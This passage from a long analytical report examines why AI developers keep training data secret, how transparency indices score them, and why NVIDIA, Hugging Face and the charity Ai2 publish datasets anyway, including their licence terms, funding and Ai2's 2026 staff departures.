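Oderinwale and Kazlauskas mark only News Corp's licence as exclusive. A single case cannot show how much exclusivity adds to the price. News Corp receives a little over $50 million a year, less than Google pays Reddit for a non-exclusive licence.

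These deals are a small and possibly unrepresentative part of the market. Jia, Oala and colleagues (2026), in *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators*, collected 73 publicly known deals, 57 of which disclosed no sum. The other 16 totaled $677.3 million, and News Corp's $250 million would be more than a third of that. OpenAI was the buyer in 24 of the 73 deals, four times as many as Google.

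Buyers have a reason to keep licensed data secret, because publishing it would spare their rivals the same expense. Suppose a company licenses an archive for $20 million a year and two competitors want the same archive. If the company published it, each competitor would save $20 million a year.

The seller has an even stronger interest in secrecy. Shutterstock sold four companies access to its images, and at $25–30 million each the deals would be worth $100–120 million. If one of the four had put the images online publicly, Shutterstock could hardly have sold them to the others. A typical licence therefore gives the buyer access for a limited time and leaves ownership with the seller, so the buyer may not release the material to the public. Some contracts add other restrictions. Wiley allows use only in a controlled environment, and HarperCollins limits how much of a book a model may reproduce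 word for word.

An exclusive deal can prevent publication because the buyer has paid to keep rivals out. A non-exclusive deal can prevent it just as effectively, because the seller needs every buyer to keep the material private so that it can sell it again. Most of the contracts are private, so outsiders know these restrictions only in outline.

Companies also rarely say whose data they have bought. In its summary for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI had to state whether it had commercial licensing agreements with copyright holders. It ticked "other" rather than "yes" or "no" and explained that it forms broad partnerships which may include access to private archives, as it had for GPT-5.2. Newspaper readers know about the News Corp deal, but OpenAI's summary does not disclose how much of the archive, if any, went into a model.

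### How many developers keep their data private

In August 2026 Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases, using "open" to mean downloadable weights unless it stated otherwise. None came with the data recipe, the detailed description of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Even so, half of the ten most-used models in Mozilla's report have licences from the open-source tradition, according to the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*.

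Chinese companies make most of the widely used open models. On OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many models, eight of the ten most used models in August 2026 had open weights, and seven of those eight came from China. According to Talisman, Chinese developers publish much more about their methods than American ones do. DeepSeek submitted its R1 model to the journal Nature for review by eight outside experts and disclosed that one stage of training had cost $294,000. But DeepSeek and Alibaba, another Chinese company, were among the companies that revealed little about their training data.

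The most detailed evidence comes from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, an annual scorecard by researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other American universities. For the 2025 edition, Wan and colleagues checked thirteen companies against 100 yes-or-no questions about their main models. Seven companies submitted their own reports, and the researchers compiled reports for the other six from public documents. Two researchers independently scored every answer, and each company could contest its result.

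Twelve of the questions covered how a company acquired its data, such as whether it named its largest public datasets, licensed sources and sources of AI-written text. Five covered the data itself: its size, languages and subjects, whether any third party had direct access to it, and whether the company had described it well enough for others to replicate it.

| Company | Main model's weights | Data acquisition | Data properties |
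|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Open | 100% | 100% |
| AI21 Labs | Open | 92% | 0% |
| Writer | Closed | 58% | 40% |
| Meta | Open | 33% | 20% |
| Google | Closed | 33% | 0% |
| Anthropic | Closed | 25% | 0% |
| Alibaba | Open | 17% | 20% |
| DeepSeek | Open | 17% | 20% |
| Amazon | Closed | 17% | 0% |
| OpenAI | Closed | 8% | 0% |
| Mistral, Midjourney, xAI | Closed | 0% | 0% |
| **Average of all thirteen** | | **31%** | **15%** |

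Data properties had the lowest average score of any major topic in the index. Without IBM, the average would have been 8 per cent. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek each scored one point out of five, for disclosing the size of their data. A company with full marks may still not let the public download a dataset, because giving a single third party access was enough for the question on access.

Only IBM named its licensed sources. Confidentiality clauses probably do not fully explain why the others did not, because the researchers generally gave a company the point if it clearly explained that a contract prevented disclosure. No company published how much its training data overlapped with the benchmarks it used to test its model, so outsiders cannot tell how much contamination has inflated the scores.

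Companies were already secretive about data when *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* began in 2023. It gave ten developers an average of 20 per cent on data that year, and four of them, including Anthropic and Amazon, scored zero. The data average has since dropped to 15 per cent, but this may mean little because the researchers have rewritten most of the questions. The overall average, which covers everything from computing to usage policies, rose from 37 to 58 between 2023 and 2024. It fell to about 41 the following year, when Meta's score halved although its main model still had open weights.

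The pattern fits the competitive explanation fairly well. Many companies release weights, which attract users, but very few release the data, which would help others train a replacement. IBM's full marks also fit, because it sells mainly to businesses and gives its models away, and so has little income from access to lose. Writer is harder to explain, because it does sell access and still disclosed more about its data than most. Wan and colleagues conclude that transparency is largely a company's own choice, since neither competition nor the law stopped a few from disclosing nearly everything. They also name copyright lawsuits as a reason for secrecy about data, and it is impossible to tell from the scores whether a company's motive was legal or commercial.

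NVIDIA, which publishes large training datasets, declined to take part, so the index's average leaves out the biggest commercial exception.

### Whether data recipes leak anyway

Secrecy would give a company little advantage if rivals soon learned its methods anyway, and they can do so in several ways, including when employees change jobs. Talisman notes that only three of the thirteen people who founded OpenAI in 2015 were still there at the end of 2024. In 2025 Meta put its research laboratory under Alexandr Wang, whose company, Scale AI, prepared training data. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas list the accompanying investment as $14.3 billion for 49 per cent of Scale.

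Published papers spread methods quickly too. In February 2024 DeepSeek described a way to train models on problems with checkable answers, and developers across the industry now use it through a free software library. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, a research charity, observed that Chinese companies' thorough reports are "de-risking ideas for their peer companies". Other companies can read about the version that worked without paying for the failed experiments.

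Outsiders can even learn something from a product itself. A language model depends on a tokenizer, a program that splits text into tokens, and OpenAI publishes its tokenizers. Developers build one by repeatedly merging the pair of symbols that occurs most often in a sample of text, so the order of the merges contains clues about the sample. *Data Mixture Inference* (2024) used this order to estimate what kinds of text each sample held:

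- GPT-2's tokenizer came from text that was 99.1 per cent English, which agrees with OpenAI's own account of WebText.
- The sample for GPT-3.5 was 62.6 per cent computer code, 27.3 per cent web pages and 6.8 per cent books.
- The sample for GPT-4o was 39 per cent non-English, against 3.2 per cent for GPT-3.5.

OpenAI had not disclosed these proportions for GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o, so the method did reveal part of how they were made. But it measures the text used to train the tokenizer, which may differ from the text used to train the model. OpenAI reused GPT-2's tokenizer for GPT-3, whose training data was quite different, and GPT-3.5's tokenizer for GPT-4. The method would therefore have missed the two book collections in GPT-3's training data.

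Defenders of secrecy can reply that these routes spread ideas and rough proportions but seldom the data itself. A rival who learns that 62.6 per cent of a sample was code still does not know which code it was or how to filter it. An engineer who changes employers may remember that a filter worked well, but cannot lawfully take the filtered text, the licence to a newspaper archive or the customers' conversations.

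The Pile, released in 2020, includes a recreation of OpenAI's WebText, which was possible because the links were public and the rule for selecting them was simple. OpenAI's Books1 and Books2 were not available, so The Pile uses other collections of books, including one from a private file-sharing site. The share of data that outsiders cannot collect has probably grown since then, because companies have added licensed archives, customers' conversations and commissioned work to what they take from the web.

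Leaks also take time. A former employee knows the recipe for the last model better than the recipe for the next one, and a paper usually appears after its authors have used the method. A company that published its dataset on the day it released a model would immediately give every competitor information they would otherwise get late and in pieces through leaks. When a lead is about four months, a delay of a few weeks may be worth protecting.

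Nobody knows how much of that lead comes from secret data. Open-weight developers have stayed within a few months of the leaders without access to the leaders' training data, so either they can build good enough data themselves or data matters less than Sutskever implied. Closed companies have more computing power, which could account for much of the remaining gap.

The reply is weakest for filtered web text. Every developer can start from the same public crawl, and IBM's $4 million suggests that filtering for a small model costs little by industry standards. A company could release its filtered pages without breaking a licence or exposing customers' conversations, and a determined competitor could do similar filtering anyway. Secrecy probably protects a shorter lead for filtered text than for a licensed archive, which a rival may have to pay for, or for conversations, which no rival can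 buy.

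## The view that some companies gain by publishing data

Under the publishing rule, companies that sell access to their models have reason to keep their data secret, but a company that earns more when other people build AI can gain by publishing it. On this view, commercial pressure closes most data but also leads some companies to release theirs. The best evidence is NVIDIA, which sells the chips on which most developers train their models and has published trillions of tokens of training text since 2025.

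### What NVIDIA publishes

Nemotron is NVIDIA's name for a family of open-weight language models and the data and software behind them. The first Nemotron model came out in November 2023, but according to Interconnects, NVIDIA did not begin releasing pretraining data until 2025.

On 18 August 2025 NVIDIA published 6.6 trillion tokens of text, about thirteen times as much as OpenAI had gathered for GPT-3. This was most of the pretraining data for a new model, Nemotron Nano 2, and NVIDIA called the release a first for a leading open model of its kind. The figures below come from NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Pre-Training-Dataset-v1 Release*.

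| Type of data | Tokens (billions) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered English web pages from Common Crawl | 3,360 | 51% |
| Web pages rewritten by AI models | 1,257 | 19% |
| Questions and answers | 693 | 11% |
| Translated questions and answers | 558 | 8% |
| Mathematics, including worked examples | 397 | 6% |
| Synthetic computer code | 175 | 3% |
| Other worked examples | 146 | 2% |
| **Total** | **6,586** | **100%** |

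Most of the second half is synthetic data, which is training data written by an AI model. NVIDIA produced the rewritten pages, questions and translations with the open-weight models Qwen3, from Alibaba, and Mistral Nemo, which NVIDIA had built with the French company Mistral. It could make this data partly because Alibaba had released Qwen3's weights. NVIDIA warns that anyone who distributes a model trained on the collection may have to follow licence terms set by Alibaba and DeepSeek, whose models also wrote some of the text.

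NVIDIA has since added to the collection. In *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (December 2025), its paper on the next generation of models, it promised to release "all data for which we hold redistribution rights". The largest of those models, with 550 billion parameters, followed in June 2026. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) lists the data released with it, including 173 billion tokens of recent GitHub code and a set of synthetic legal texts. When NVIDIA added the legal texts to the pretraining data of a smaller model, that model's average score rose from 64.6 to 74.7 on NVIDIA's own approximation of LegalBench, a benchmark of legal reasoning. The legal set holds only 4.3 billion tokens, so a small, well-chosen dataset can make a large difference.

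NVIDIA (2026) reports 226 training datasets for its June model, totaling 14.8 trillion tokens. The pretraining collections it has published contain about 12 trillion, or roughly four fifths.

NVIDIA also publishes post-training data. Its reference page *LLM Info* (August 2026) lists about 50 million samples in total, plus about 2 million practice tasks for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and learns from the score. One set has 347,000 mathematics problems with 7 million worked solutions, and another has 326,000 questions and answers drawn from the financial filings of large American companies.

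In September, NVIDIA published *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026), a paper on training a model for the International Mathematical Olympiad. With it, the company released the training problems and a benchmark of 200 new problems written with the mathematician Titu Andreescu. On 16 November, NVIDIA announced nearly 50,000 chemistry questions for training and testing models.

NVIDIA also publishes data for robots and cars, whose makers cannot get much of what they need from web text. Catanzaro's *NVIDIA Launches Open Models and Data to Accelerate AI Innovation* reports that by late 2025 the company had released 1,700 hours of car sensor recordings from the United States and Europe. Its training data for GR00T, a family of models for humanoid robots, had become one of the ten most downloaded datasets in the history of Hugging Face, the website where most developers share models and data. Catanzaro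 counted 250 open NVIDIA datasets there but did not state the licence for the driving or robot data.

### Which of it is open

The licences matter because they vary so much. *LLM Info* sorts the language data as follows.

| Data | Licence | What users may do |
|---|---|---|
| Main web, mathematics and code collections for pretraining | NVIDIA Data Agreement for Model Training | Train their own models, including commercial ones, but not pass the data on |
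| Most post-training data, in about 50 datasets | CC BY 4.0, a Creative Commons licence | Use and share it for any purpose, with credit |
| Two smaller collections, ClimbMix and ClimbLab | CC BY-NC 4.0 | Use and share it with credit, but not commercially |

Developers who want the pretraining collections must request access on Hugging Face and accept the agreement, which NVIDIA (2025) dated 15 August, three days before the first release. Users may train models on the data, and they own the resulting models. They may not share the data, keep it for any other purpose or put it under an open-source licence. They need NVIDIA's written consent to publish test results about the data, but not about their own models. Anyone who joins a lawsuit against NVIDIA over the datasets loses access immediately.

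NVIDIA's terms allow commercial training but leave little room for other research, almost the reverse of ImageNet's, which allowed research but not commercial use. The agreement does not clearly permit anyone to search the 6.6 trillion tokens for benchmark questions or private addresses and publish a list of them. NVIDIA's *Nemotron’s Open Secret* (2025) nonetheless advertises the data as something developers can inspect. *LLM Info*, however, describes the pretraining licences as "revocable, non-transferable, training-only" and says they do not make the data open in the usual sense.

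The split probably reflects who owns the text. NVIDIA generated most of its post-training data itself and can license that text freely. The web collections contain other people's writing, and the agreement requires each user to make sure that training on it is lawful.

Most developers care mainly about whether they are allowed to train on the data. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes a model built so that Europeans need not depend on foreign suppliers, but its tables list about 890 billion tokens of code from NVIDIA's collections. The model also trained twice on NVIDIA's 191 billion tokens of worked mathematics. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI told Catanzaro in the Interconnects interview that his team looks at hardly anyone's data but NVIDIA's when it revises its post-training.

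### Why a chip company gives data away

Bryan Catanzaro, the NVIDIA vice-president who calls Nemotron a business decision rather than charity, gave Interconnects two reasons for it.

The first reason is that NVIDIA needs to know what chips to build. An AI chip is fast because its designers sped up a few kinds of calculation and ignored the rest, so they have to know which calculations future models will need. NVIDIA cannot simply ask its customers, because the answers come from expensive experiments and AI companies guard the results closely. Catanzaro said that Meta, for example, helps as much as it can, but can only tell a supplier so much. This secrecy is one reason NVIDIA trains its own models.

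NVIDIA, for example, built its Blackwell chips to do very fast arithmetic on four-bit numbers, which can take only sixteen values. Most teams train a model with more precise numbers and compress it afterwards, which loses some accuracy. NVIDIA trained its larger Nemotron models in four bits from the start, partly to find out whether this would work and partly to show customers how to do it.

The second reason is that NVIDIA's market grows whenever AI does. The company sells to cloud providers, start-ups, old industrial firms and governments, so it doesn't much matter to it which of them succeeds. Catanzaro compared open models to the internet, which retailers and hospitals adapted in different ways because its technology was open to all.

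Only the second reason directly explains publication, because NVIDIA could train models, learn what it needs for its chips and keep both the models and the data private. In a 2026 interview with the newsletter ByteByteGo, Catanzaro argued that release also helps with the first aim, because a company can easily fool itself about a model that no outsider has used. That is a fair argument for publishing a model, but a weaker one for publishing 6.6 trillion tokens of training text.

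His colleague Jonathan Cohen, NVIDIA's vice-president of applied research, made a better case for publishing data in the company's 2025 podcast *What Open Source Teaches Us About Making AI Better*. Customers get the benefit of a faster chip when they buy it. But if NVIDIA finds a mixture of data that shortens training, it has no hardware to ship, so Cohen thought the only way to deliver the improvement was to share the data and explain it. Catanzaro said in the same conversation that revisions to the Nemotron pretraining data had made pretraining four times faster. For NVIDIA, better data is a way to improve its computers, much like better software.

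A gain of that size could also hurt NVIDIA. A developer who needed 1,000 chips for three months would need only 250 with data that is four times as efficient, and if nothing else changed, NVIDIA would lose three quarters of the sale. Catanzaro answers that the developer will use the same computing power to train a much better model. The leading AI companies have kept buying more chips as training became more efficient, but a hospital or a bank that wants one adequate model may be less likely to do so.

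The size of the gain also depends on who uses the data. The largest buyers of chips have their own datasets and would buy as many chips without NVIDIA's data. Free data makes the most difference to universities, start-ups and national projects that could not otherwise have trained a model, and every chip they buy or rent is an extra sale. These customers are small today, and much of the return is therefore still to come.

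Catanzaro's own career shows how long that can take. In about 2006, when he was a graduate student at Berkeley, NVIDIA's chief scientist visited to promote CUDA, new software for programming the company's graphics chips. Catanzaro spent fifteen minutes moving one piece of his machine-learning code to CUDA, found that it ran about 200 times faster, and changed the direction of his work. AlexNet came out of the same kind of outreach some years later. Catanzaro told Interconnects that NVIDIA is now asking how to help "the Alex Krizhevsky of the future".

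Rival chipmakers can benefit too, because the data agreement doesn't require users to train on NVIDIA's chips. A developer could train on the data using chips rented from Google. Lambert thinks NVIDIA gains anyway, because a research community that works mainly on its chips helps the company keep up with new methods. Catanzaro replied that NVIDIA is not trying to prevent competition, but he agreed that staying engaged with researchers is in its interest.

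NVIDIA's Nemotron programme is expensive. Catanzaro estimated in January 2026 that about 500 people were working on it more or less full time, and that about 2,000 had been invited to its staff meeting. Publishing the data adds little to that cost, but it carries a legal risk, which he did not deny. He said openness took courage, and that the company had been "a little gun-shy" about it until its view of the benefits changed during 2025. He also said NVIDIA can share more than some other organisations because it works with companies across the industry and does not depend on its models for its income.

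### A hosting platform and a start-up

Companies that don't sell chips can also gain by publishing data. In April 2024, Hugging Face released FineWeb, about 15 trillion tokens of English web text filtered from Common Crawl, under a licence that allows commercial use and copying. The company hosts public models and datasets for free and sells private accounts, storage and computing. Its site becomes more useful as more people put their work there, and a widely used dataset brings in developers who may later buy the company's paid services.

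Hugging Face also gains from other publishers' data. According to *LLM Info*, people downloaded the fifty most popular Nemotron repositories on the site about 19 million times in the 30 days to August 2026. But downloads cost a host money, and the traffic is worth having only if enough visitors become customers. FineWeb's licence also lets a competing host offer the same files, though Hugging Face keeps the reputation for having made them, which is harder to copy.

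A start-up can publish a dataset to advertise its skill. Essential AI, founded by two of the inventors of the transformer, the design behind most language models, published Essential-Web in 2025. It contains 24 trillion tokens of web text, with every document labelled by subject, type of page and quality. Giving away one good dataset partly avoids Kenneth Arrow's paradox, that buyers cannot judge information until they have it and then no longer need to buy it. Customers and investors can use the free dataset to judge the skill that will go into the next one, which the start-up can sell. The likely reward is a stronger reputation rather than direct income, and it is difficult to measure.

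NVIDIA itself used both companies' work. It lists Essential-Web and a later version of FineWeb among the sources for its June 2026 model, and it generated 28 billion tokens of synthetic text from Essential-Web. It also still lists OpenWebText2, the volunteers' 2020 imitation of OpenAI's WebText. Each publisher benefits from the larger and cleaner collections that others build. Catanzaro mentioned learning from other open projects as one of the benefits of taking part.

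Lambert recalled that for a long time the best pretraining dataset came from one of two or three sources, including Hugging Face and his own institute. With so few sources, people in the field would notice the loss of any one.

### Lambert's doubt and Meta's retreat

Lambert is one of the best-known advocates of open models in the United States, and in 2025 he started the ATOM Project, a campaign for more American investment in them. But he thinks very few businesses have a financial reason to release one, and he told Catanzaro that only a company like NVIDIA has an "obvious business model for open models". NVIDIA pays part of a grant to his institute, so he is not entirely independent of the company.

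A company that releases an open model may not profit from it, because other firms can sell access to the model without paying its maker. NVIDIA is unusual because it makes money no matter who runs the model, as long as they use its chips.

Companies without such a position often release open models, which is one objection to this argument. OpenAI released two in 2025, and Lambert was struck by their popularity. But OpenAI kept its best models closed and published no training data with the open ones. A company can release a weaker model for publicity while still selling a stronger one. It cannot release its main training data as easily, because rivals could use it to compete with its best product. If Lambert is right about models, even fewer companies should have a reason to publish the data behind them.

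Hugging Face and Essential AI are consistent with his view, since neither depended on selling a leading model when it published its data. Their rewards are also much smaller than NVIDIA's, enough to justify filtering a public web archive but probably not paying thousands of experts to write examples.

Meta is the harder test of this view, because it earns its money from advertising and still became more cautious about releasing its models. In July 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued in an essay favouring open AI that releasing the Llama models would not undercut Meta's revenue, because Meta did not sell access to models. He also wanted to avoid depending on a rival's technology and expected outsiders to improve Llama. In July 2025 he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released, citing safety. Lambert, who had admired Zuckerberg's original argument, said in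 January 2026 that Zuckerberg "changed his mind" and that the vision had faded.

Meta's openness had never gone as far as NVIDIA's, since it released weights but not the pretraining data.

Having another source of income is evidently not enough to keep a company publishing data. The free product also has to help sell the paid one. Developers who train models on NVIDIA's data need chips, which NVIDIA sells, but outside developers do not help Meta sell more advertisements. Meta gained mainly from outside improvements and reputation, and those gains are small enough for a change of plan to outweigh them.

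Suppose, with invented figures, that an advertising company expects to gain $30 million from outside improvements and $5 million from reputation if it publishes a dataset. It also expects to lose $20 million by giving up its lead and $10 million in legal costs, so it gains $5 million overall. If it then decides to compete for the best model, and giving up its lead costs $30 million instead, it loses $5 million by publishing. The chip seller in the earlier example would still gain $50 million after the same change.

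This fits what happened at Meta. In the summer of 2025 the company put Alexandr Wang in charge of its AI research and began spending heavily to catch up with the leaders. Zuckerberg gave safety as the reason for becoming less open, and both safety and competition may have been real motives. Meta gained little from openness, so it had little reason to maintain it.

### What NVIDIA keeps back

NVIDIA's promise covers only data that it has the right to redistribute. Its page for the June 2026 model shows how much lies outside that limit:

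- Data from other companies that the public cannot obtain, such as programming problems from the recruitment site HackerRank and a collection of translations from TAUS, a language-data company.
- NVIDIA's own private sets, including data for software repair, programming contests and very long documents, as well as puzzles such as Sudoku.
- Sets that it bought from Mercor and Turing, two companies that supply expert-made training data. Mercor's contains tasks for a model to carry out on a computer's command line.

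The page lists no sizes for most of these, and token counts would be a poor measure of their value. A few thousand well-designed tasks can take more expert time than a trillion tokens of filtered web pages. The four fifths of tokens that NVIDIA has published may therefore account for a much smaller share of what the data cost.

Licence terms could explain why NVIDIA withholds the data it bought from HackerRank, Mercor and Turing, but they less easily explain why it withholds sets it made itself. Some of those sets may contain other companies' material, and some may not have seemed worth releasing. They may also be the sets NVIDIA most wants to keep, but it has not given its reasons.

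The datasets NVIDIA withholds are mostly for post-training, particularly reinforcement learning. Catanzaro, an NVIDIA vice-president, told ByteByteGo that a lack of variety in the environments where models practise, rather than a lack of data or computing, is holding back progress. NVIDIA has published 55 such environments, but it also buys some of this scarce material and keeps it private.

Nemotron 4 will further test the promise. On 1 December 2026 NVIDIA announced that the first Nemotron 4 model would arrive in early 2027, built with data and expertise from the Nemotron Coalition, a group of companies it had formed in March. The founding members include Mistral, the search company Perplexity and Cursor, which makes a programming tool. If members contribute data that NVIDIA has no right to redistribute, the models could improve while NVIDIA publishes a smaller share of their training data.

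### If NVIDIA's interest changed

Catanzaro describes open models as a long-term commitment. He told ByteByteGo that CUDA took more than a decade to prove its worth and that NVIDIA had stuck with it. For the largest Nemotron 3 model and later models, the company replaced its own licence with a more permissive one from the Linux Foundation. But as of August 2026, it had not relaxed the agreement on its pretraining data.

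Several developments could reduce what NVIDIA gains from publishing data. Google, Amazon and others design their own AI chips, and if new developers mostly rented those, NVIDIA would be paying to enlarge its rivals' market. NVIDIA might also start earning more from models. It already charges companies $4,500 per chip per year for the software package they need to run its ready-made model services on their own machines, and if that business grew, NVIDIA would have more to lose by sharing data with competitors. A costly court judgment over web text could also make publishing less worthwhile.

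NVIDIA would still need to train models to design chips. That is a reason to build datasets but not to publish them, so NVIDIA could continue the programme and keep the data private, as Google always did with its JFT collection.

NVIDIA could legally cut off access to some of the data it has already released. Either side can end the data agreement with 30 days' notice. Users then have 14 days to delete their copies and must confirm the deletion in writing if NVIDIA asks. Nobody else may distribute the files, so no library or university can lawfully offer a backup. NVIDIA could also stop offering the CC BY datasets, but people who already had copies could keep using and sharing them.

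NVIDIA has given no sign that it plans to withdraw anything, and doing so would damage its standing with the developers it wants as customers. Withdrawal would not undo what people had already built. The German–English project would keep its model, which belongs to its makers under the agreement, but it could not lawfully use the same pretraining collections to train the next one.

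## The view that open data needs public or charitable money

NVIDIA can withdraw its pretraining data with 30 days' notice, and few other companies earn enough from open data to take its place. Some researchers therefore want governments and charities to pay for open datasets, as they pay for roads and libraries. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a charity in Seattle that publishes the training data of its language models, has tried this most fully. In 2026 it lost its chief executive and many of the people who built those models, but it also gained a new computing cluster and kept publishing.

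### A dataset worth more than it can earn

Suppose, with invented figures, that a collection of farming questions and answers in Swahili would cost $12 million to make. Three hundred companies and ministries would each gain $60,000 from using it, and 500 universities and small groups would each gain $10,000. The collection would be worth $23 million in all, nearly twice its cost.

If a company made the collection to sell and charged $10,000, everyone would buy, but the company would take in only $8 million and lose money. At $60,000 it would take in $18 million and make a profit, but the 500 smaller users would go without, even though giving them a copy would cost almost nothing. Data is also easy to copy. If half the larger users got the collection from one another instead of paying, the company would take in $9 million, and a company that expected this would not make the collection.

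The users could try to share the cost, but each would do better by waiting for the others to pay. A government or charity can avoid this problem by spending the $12 million itself and letting all 800 use the data.

A public funder has to guess what data is worth, because users who pay nothing give no sign of how much they value it, and so it may pay for a dataset that nobody wants. The argument for public money is weaker when one company gains enough to build and publish the data alone, as NVIDIA does with filtered web text, and stronger when many users each gain a little. In *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods*, a United Nations University report, Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues (2026) recommend supporting training data in local languages as public infrastructure. Few companies would earn much from such data.

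Once the data exists, a charity also finds publication easier than most companies do, because it has no lead over rivals to lose.

### What Ai2 releases with each Olmo model

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, started Ai2 in 2014. It had about 200 staff in early 2026. It released the first of its Olmo language models in early 2024. With Olmo 3, released in November 2025, Ai2 published the material from every stage of training, so that anyone could trace the finished model back to its data.

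| What Ai2 publishes | What an outsider can do with it |
|---|---|
| Model weights | Run the model and adapt it |
| Training data, and the proportions of each source | Search for a name, a passage or a benchmark question |
| Checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training | See when the model learned or forgot something |
| Training code | Repeat the training, or change one choice and compare |
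| Test results and side experiments | Avoid paying for the same experiments again |

Dolma 3, the text collection for Olmo 3, holds about 9.3 trillion tokens of web pages, scientific papers, computer code and mathematics problems, according to a tutorial by the cloud company DigitalOcean. That is roughly three quarters the size of the pretraining collections NVIDIA has published. Ai2 also released nine new datasets under a permissive licence with its image and video model, Molmo 2.

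Ai2 argues that openness gets more out of each hour of computing. Its *Open by design* (2026) estimates that in some cases 82 per cent of a training effort goes on exploratory work rather than on the final model. Closed companies keep the results of that work private. If a team spent $10 million on computing, $8.2 million of it on experiments, and published everything, a second team could skip many of those experiments.

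How many depends on how closely the second team's model resembles the first. The estimate comes from Ai2's own research and describes some projects rather than a typical one. But IBM's figures for its small Granite model were similar, with the final pretraining run taking a fifth of the total cost.

### What outsiders have found in the data

Researchers use open training data mainly to explain why a model behaves as it does. Yuan He, then at the University of Oxford, and colleagues used Olmo to study why language models handle some facts better than others that are supposedly equivalent. They traced the difference to how often the people or things in those facts appear in the pretraining text. Their method required counting those appearances, which nobody outside the company can do for GPT-6 Astra. Yuan He told Ai2 that Olmo "uniquely enabled" the work because it is fully open.

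Tuhin Chakrabarty's group at Stony Brook University is investigating where the distinctive language in books flagged as AI-written comes from. They use infini-gram, an Ai2 search tool that counts how often a phrase of any length occurs in very large public text collections. According to Ai2 (2026), the tool can show which expressions a passage shares with earlier writing and where that writing is.

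On 30 November 2026 Ai2 listed four kinds of problem or pattern that independent researchers had found using its open material: unintended behaviours, gaps in medical knowledge, the origins of models' reasoning, and the reuse of human-written text. Heineman (2026), who works at Ai2, adds studies of how a model acquires and forgets knowledge during training, and of how further training changes a finished model, in *A tour of data, eval, and scaling language models with Olmo*.

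Ai2 chose most of these examples. Some of the studies need only the weights and checkpoints, but those that count words or trace phrases need the training text. Their findings concern models much weaker than the ones most people use, and may not hold for the strongest. Researchers accept that limitation because they have no other way to compare a model's answers with all of its training data.

Olmo gets far fewer downloads than the best-known open-weight models. In late January 2026, Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, counted 170,000 monthly downloads of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, against 6 million for a Meta model of similar size. Pythia, a 2023 family of models with open data from the volunteer group EleutherAI, had 900,000. Pythia's largest model does no better than guessing on a standard multiple-choice test of general knowledge, so its users presumably want it for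 research rather than for its capability.

Some organisations choose Olmo for practical work. In November 2026 Ai2 reported that Nextcloud, whose collaboration software Germany's federal government uses, had adopted Olmo 3 and given the model its highest rating for ethical AI.

### Who pays for Ai2

Allen died in 2018, leaving instructions for a foundation, the Fund for Science and Technology, which has $3.1 billion and is now Ai2's largest supporter. Ai2 also receives public and corporate money. In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) awarded it $75 million and NVIDIA $77 million for a five-year project to build open AI models for scientific research. Ai2 (2025) describes the aim as a "national level fully open AI ecosystem". Four universities, in Washington, Hawaii, New Hampshire and New Mexico, are also taking part.

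Other companies help with particular costs:

- Google Cloud and Ai2 have each put $10 million into AI for cancer research.
- Google's charitable arm, Google.org, is funding a new set of climate models.
- Hugging Face agreed in August 2026 to roughly triple Ai2's storage on its site, to nearly two petabytes (two million gigabytes), and to lift the usual limits on download speed.

Somebody has to keep large files online for years and pay for the traffic, even though copying data is cheap. The storage deal solves this problem for Ai2. Hugging Face gains from visitors to its site, so the arrangement suits both sides, but it leaves Ai2's data partly reliant on a company's servers.

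### The departures of 2026

Ali Farhadi, chief executive of the nonprofit Ai2 since July 2023, stepped down in March 2026. Bill Hilf, the board chair, told GeekWire, a Seattle news site, that Farhadi wanted to do research at the largest scale, where companies spend billions of dollars a year on computing. "The cost to do extreme-scale open model research is extraordinary", Hilf said. He added that such work was very hard inside a nonprofit, and that the board had to consider whether charitable money was best spent trying to keep up. The chief operating officer, Sophie Lebrecht, also left, and Peter Clark, a founding member of Ai2, became interim chief executive.

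By mid-May, GeekWire had counted at least ten former Ai2 staff at Microsoft, including Farhadi, Lebrecht and the core of the Olmo team. Among them were Hanna Hajishirzi, a lead researcher on the NSF and NVIDIA award, and Ranjay Krishna, who had written an account of ImageNet with Fei-Fei Li. They joined a team that Microsoft had formed the previous November to build its own advanced models and rely less on OpenAI. Ai2 described the losses as "a small number of departures" and said its mission had not changed.

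The Allen foundation had also stopped giving Ai2 an overall annual budget and now considered individual proposals, according to GeekWire's sources, who said this had contributed to the departures. A spokesperson for the foundation said Ai2's work and mission remained the same.

The change matters for data because an annual budget lets managers start a project before they can say exactly what it will produce, and pay for routine work such as cleaning text and answering users' questions. Under a proposal system, they have to justify each piece of work beforehand. But proposals also let a funder compare Ai2's plans with other uses of the money and stop paying for work that nobody uses. Stinckwich and colleagues recommend a similar approach for public AI, in which renewed funding depends on regular reports of results.

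Nathan Lambert, who led Olmo's post-training, left Ai2 in mid-2026. In *Farewell Ai2*, published on Interconnects, he wrote that he had never got a large post-training project started after Olmo 3, and that fully open recipes for post-training were "falling further behind". But he said Ai2 had plenty of resources to do useful research. He sees Ai2's best work as research infrastructure, and was pleased to find many graduate students at a leading university building on Olmo.

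Ai2's data stayed public after people left for Microsoft. Anyone can still download Olmo 3's training text and retrain a model from it, so Ai2's earlier work remains useful whatever happens to Ai2. A company that lost its core team could keep its datasets private or delete them. The departures do hurt Ai2's ability to make new datasets, because that work needs people who know how to do it.

### New machines and smaller models

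The NSF and NVIDIA award paid for a cluster of NVIDIA's Blackwell Ultra chips, which Ai2 started using in May 2026, a few weeks after the departures. Noah Smith, who leads the project, stayed. Iz Beltagy, a member of the original Olmo team, returned to lead research on the models. In October Ai2 published Olmo-core 3, software for training very large models that use only part of their network for each token.

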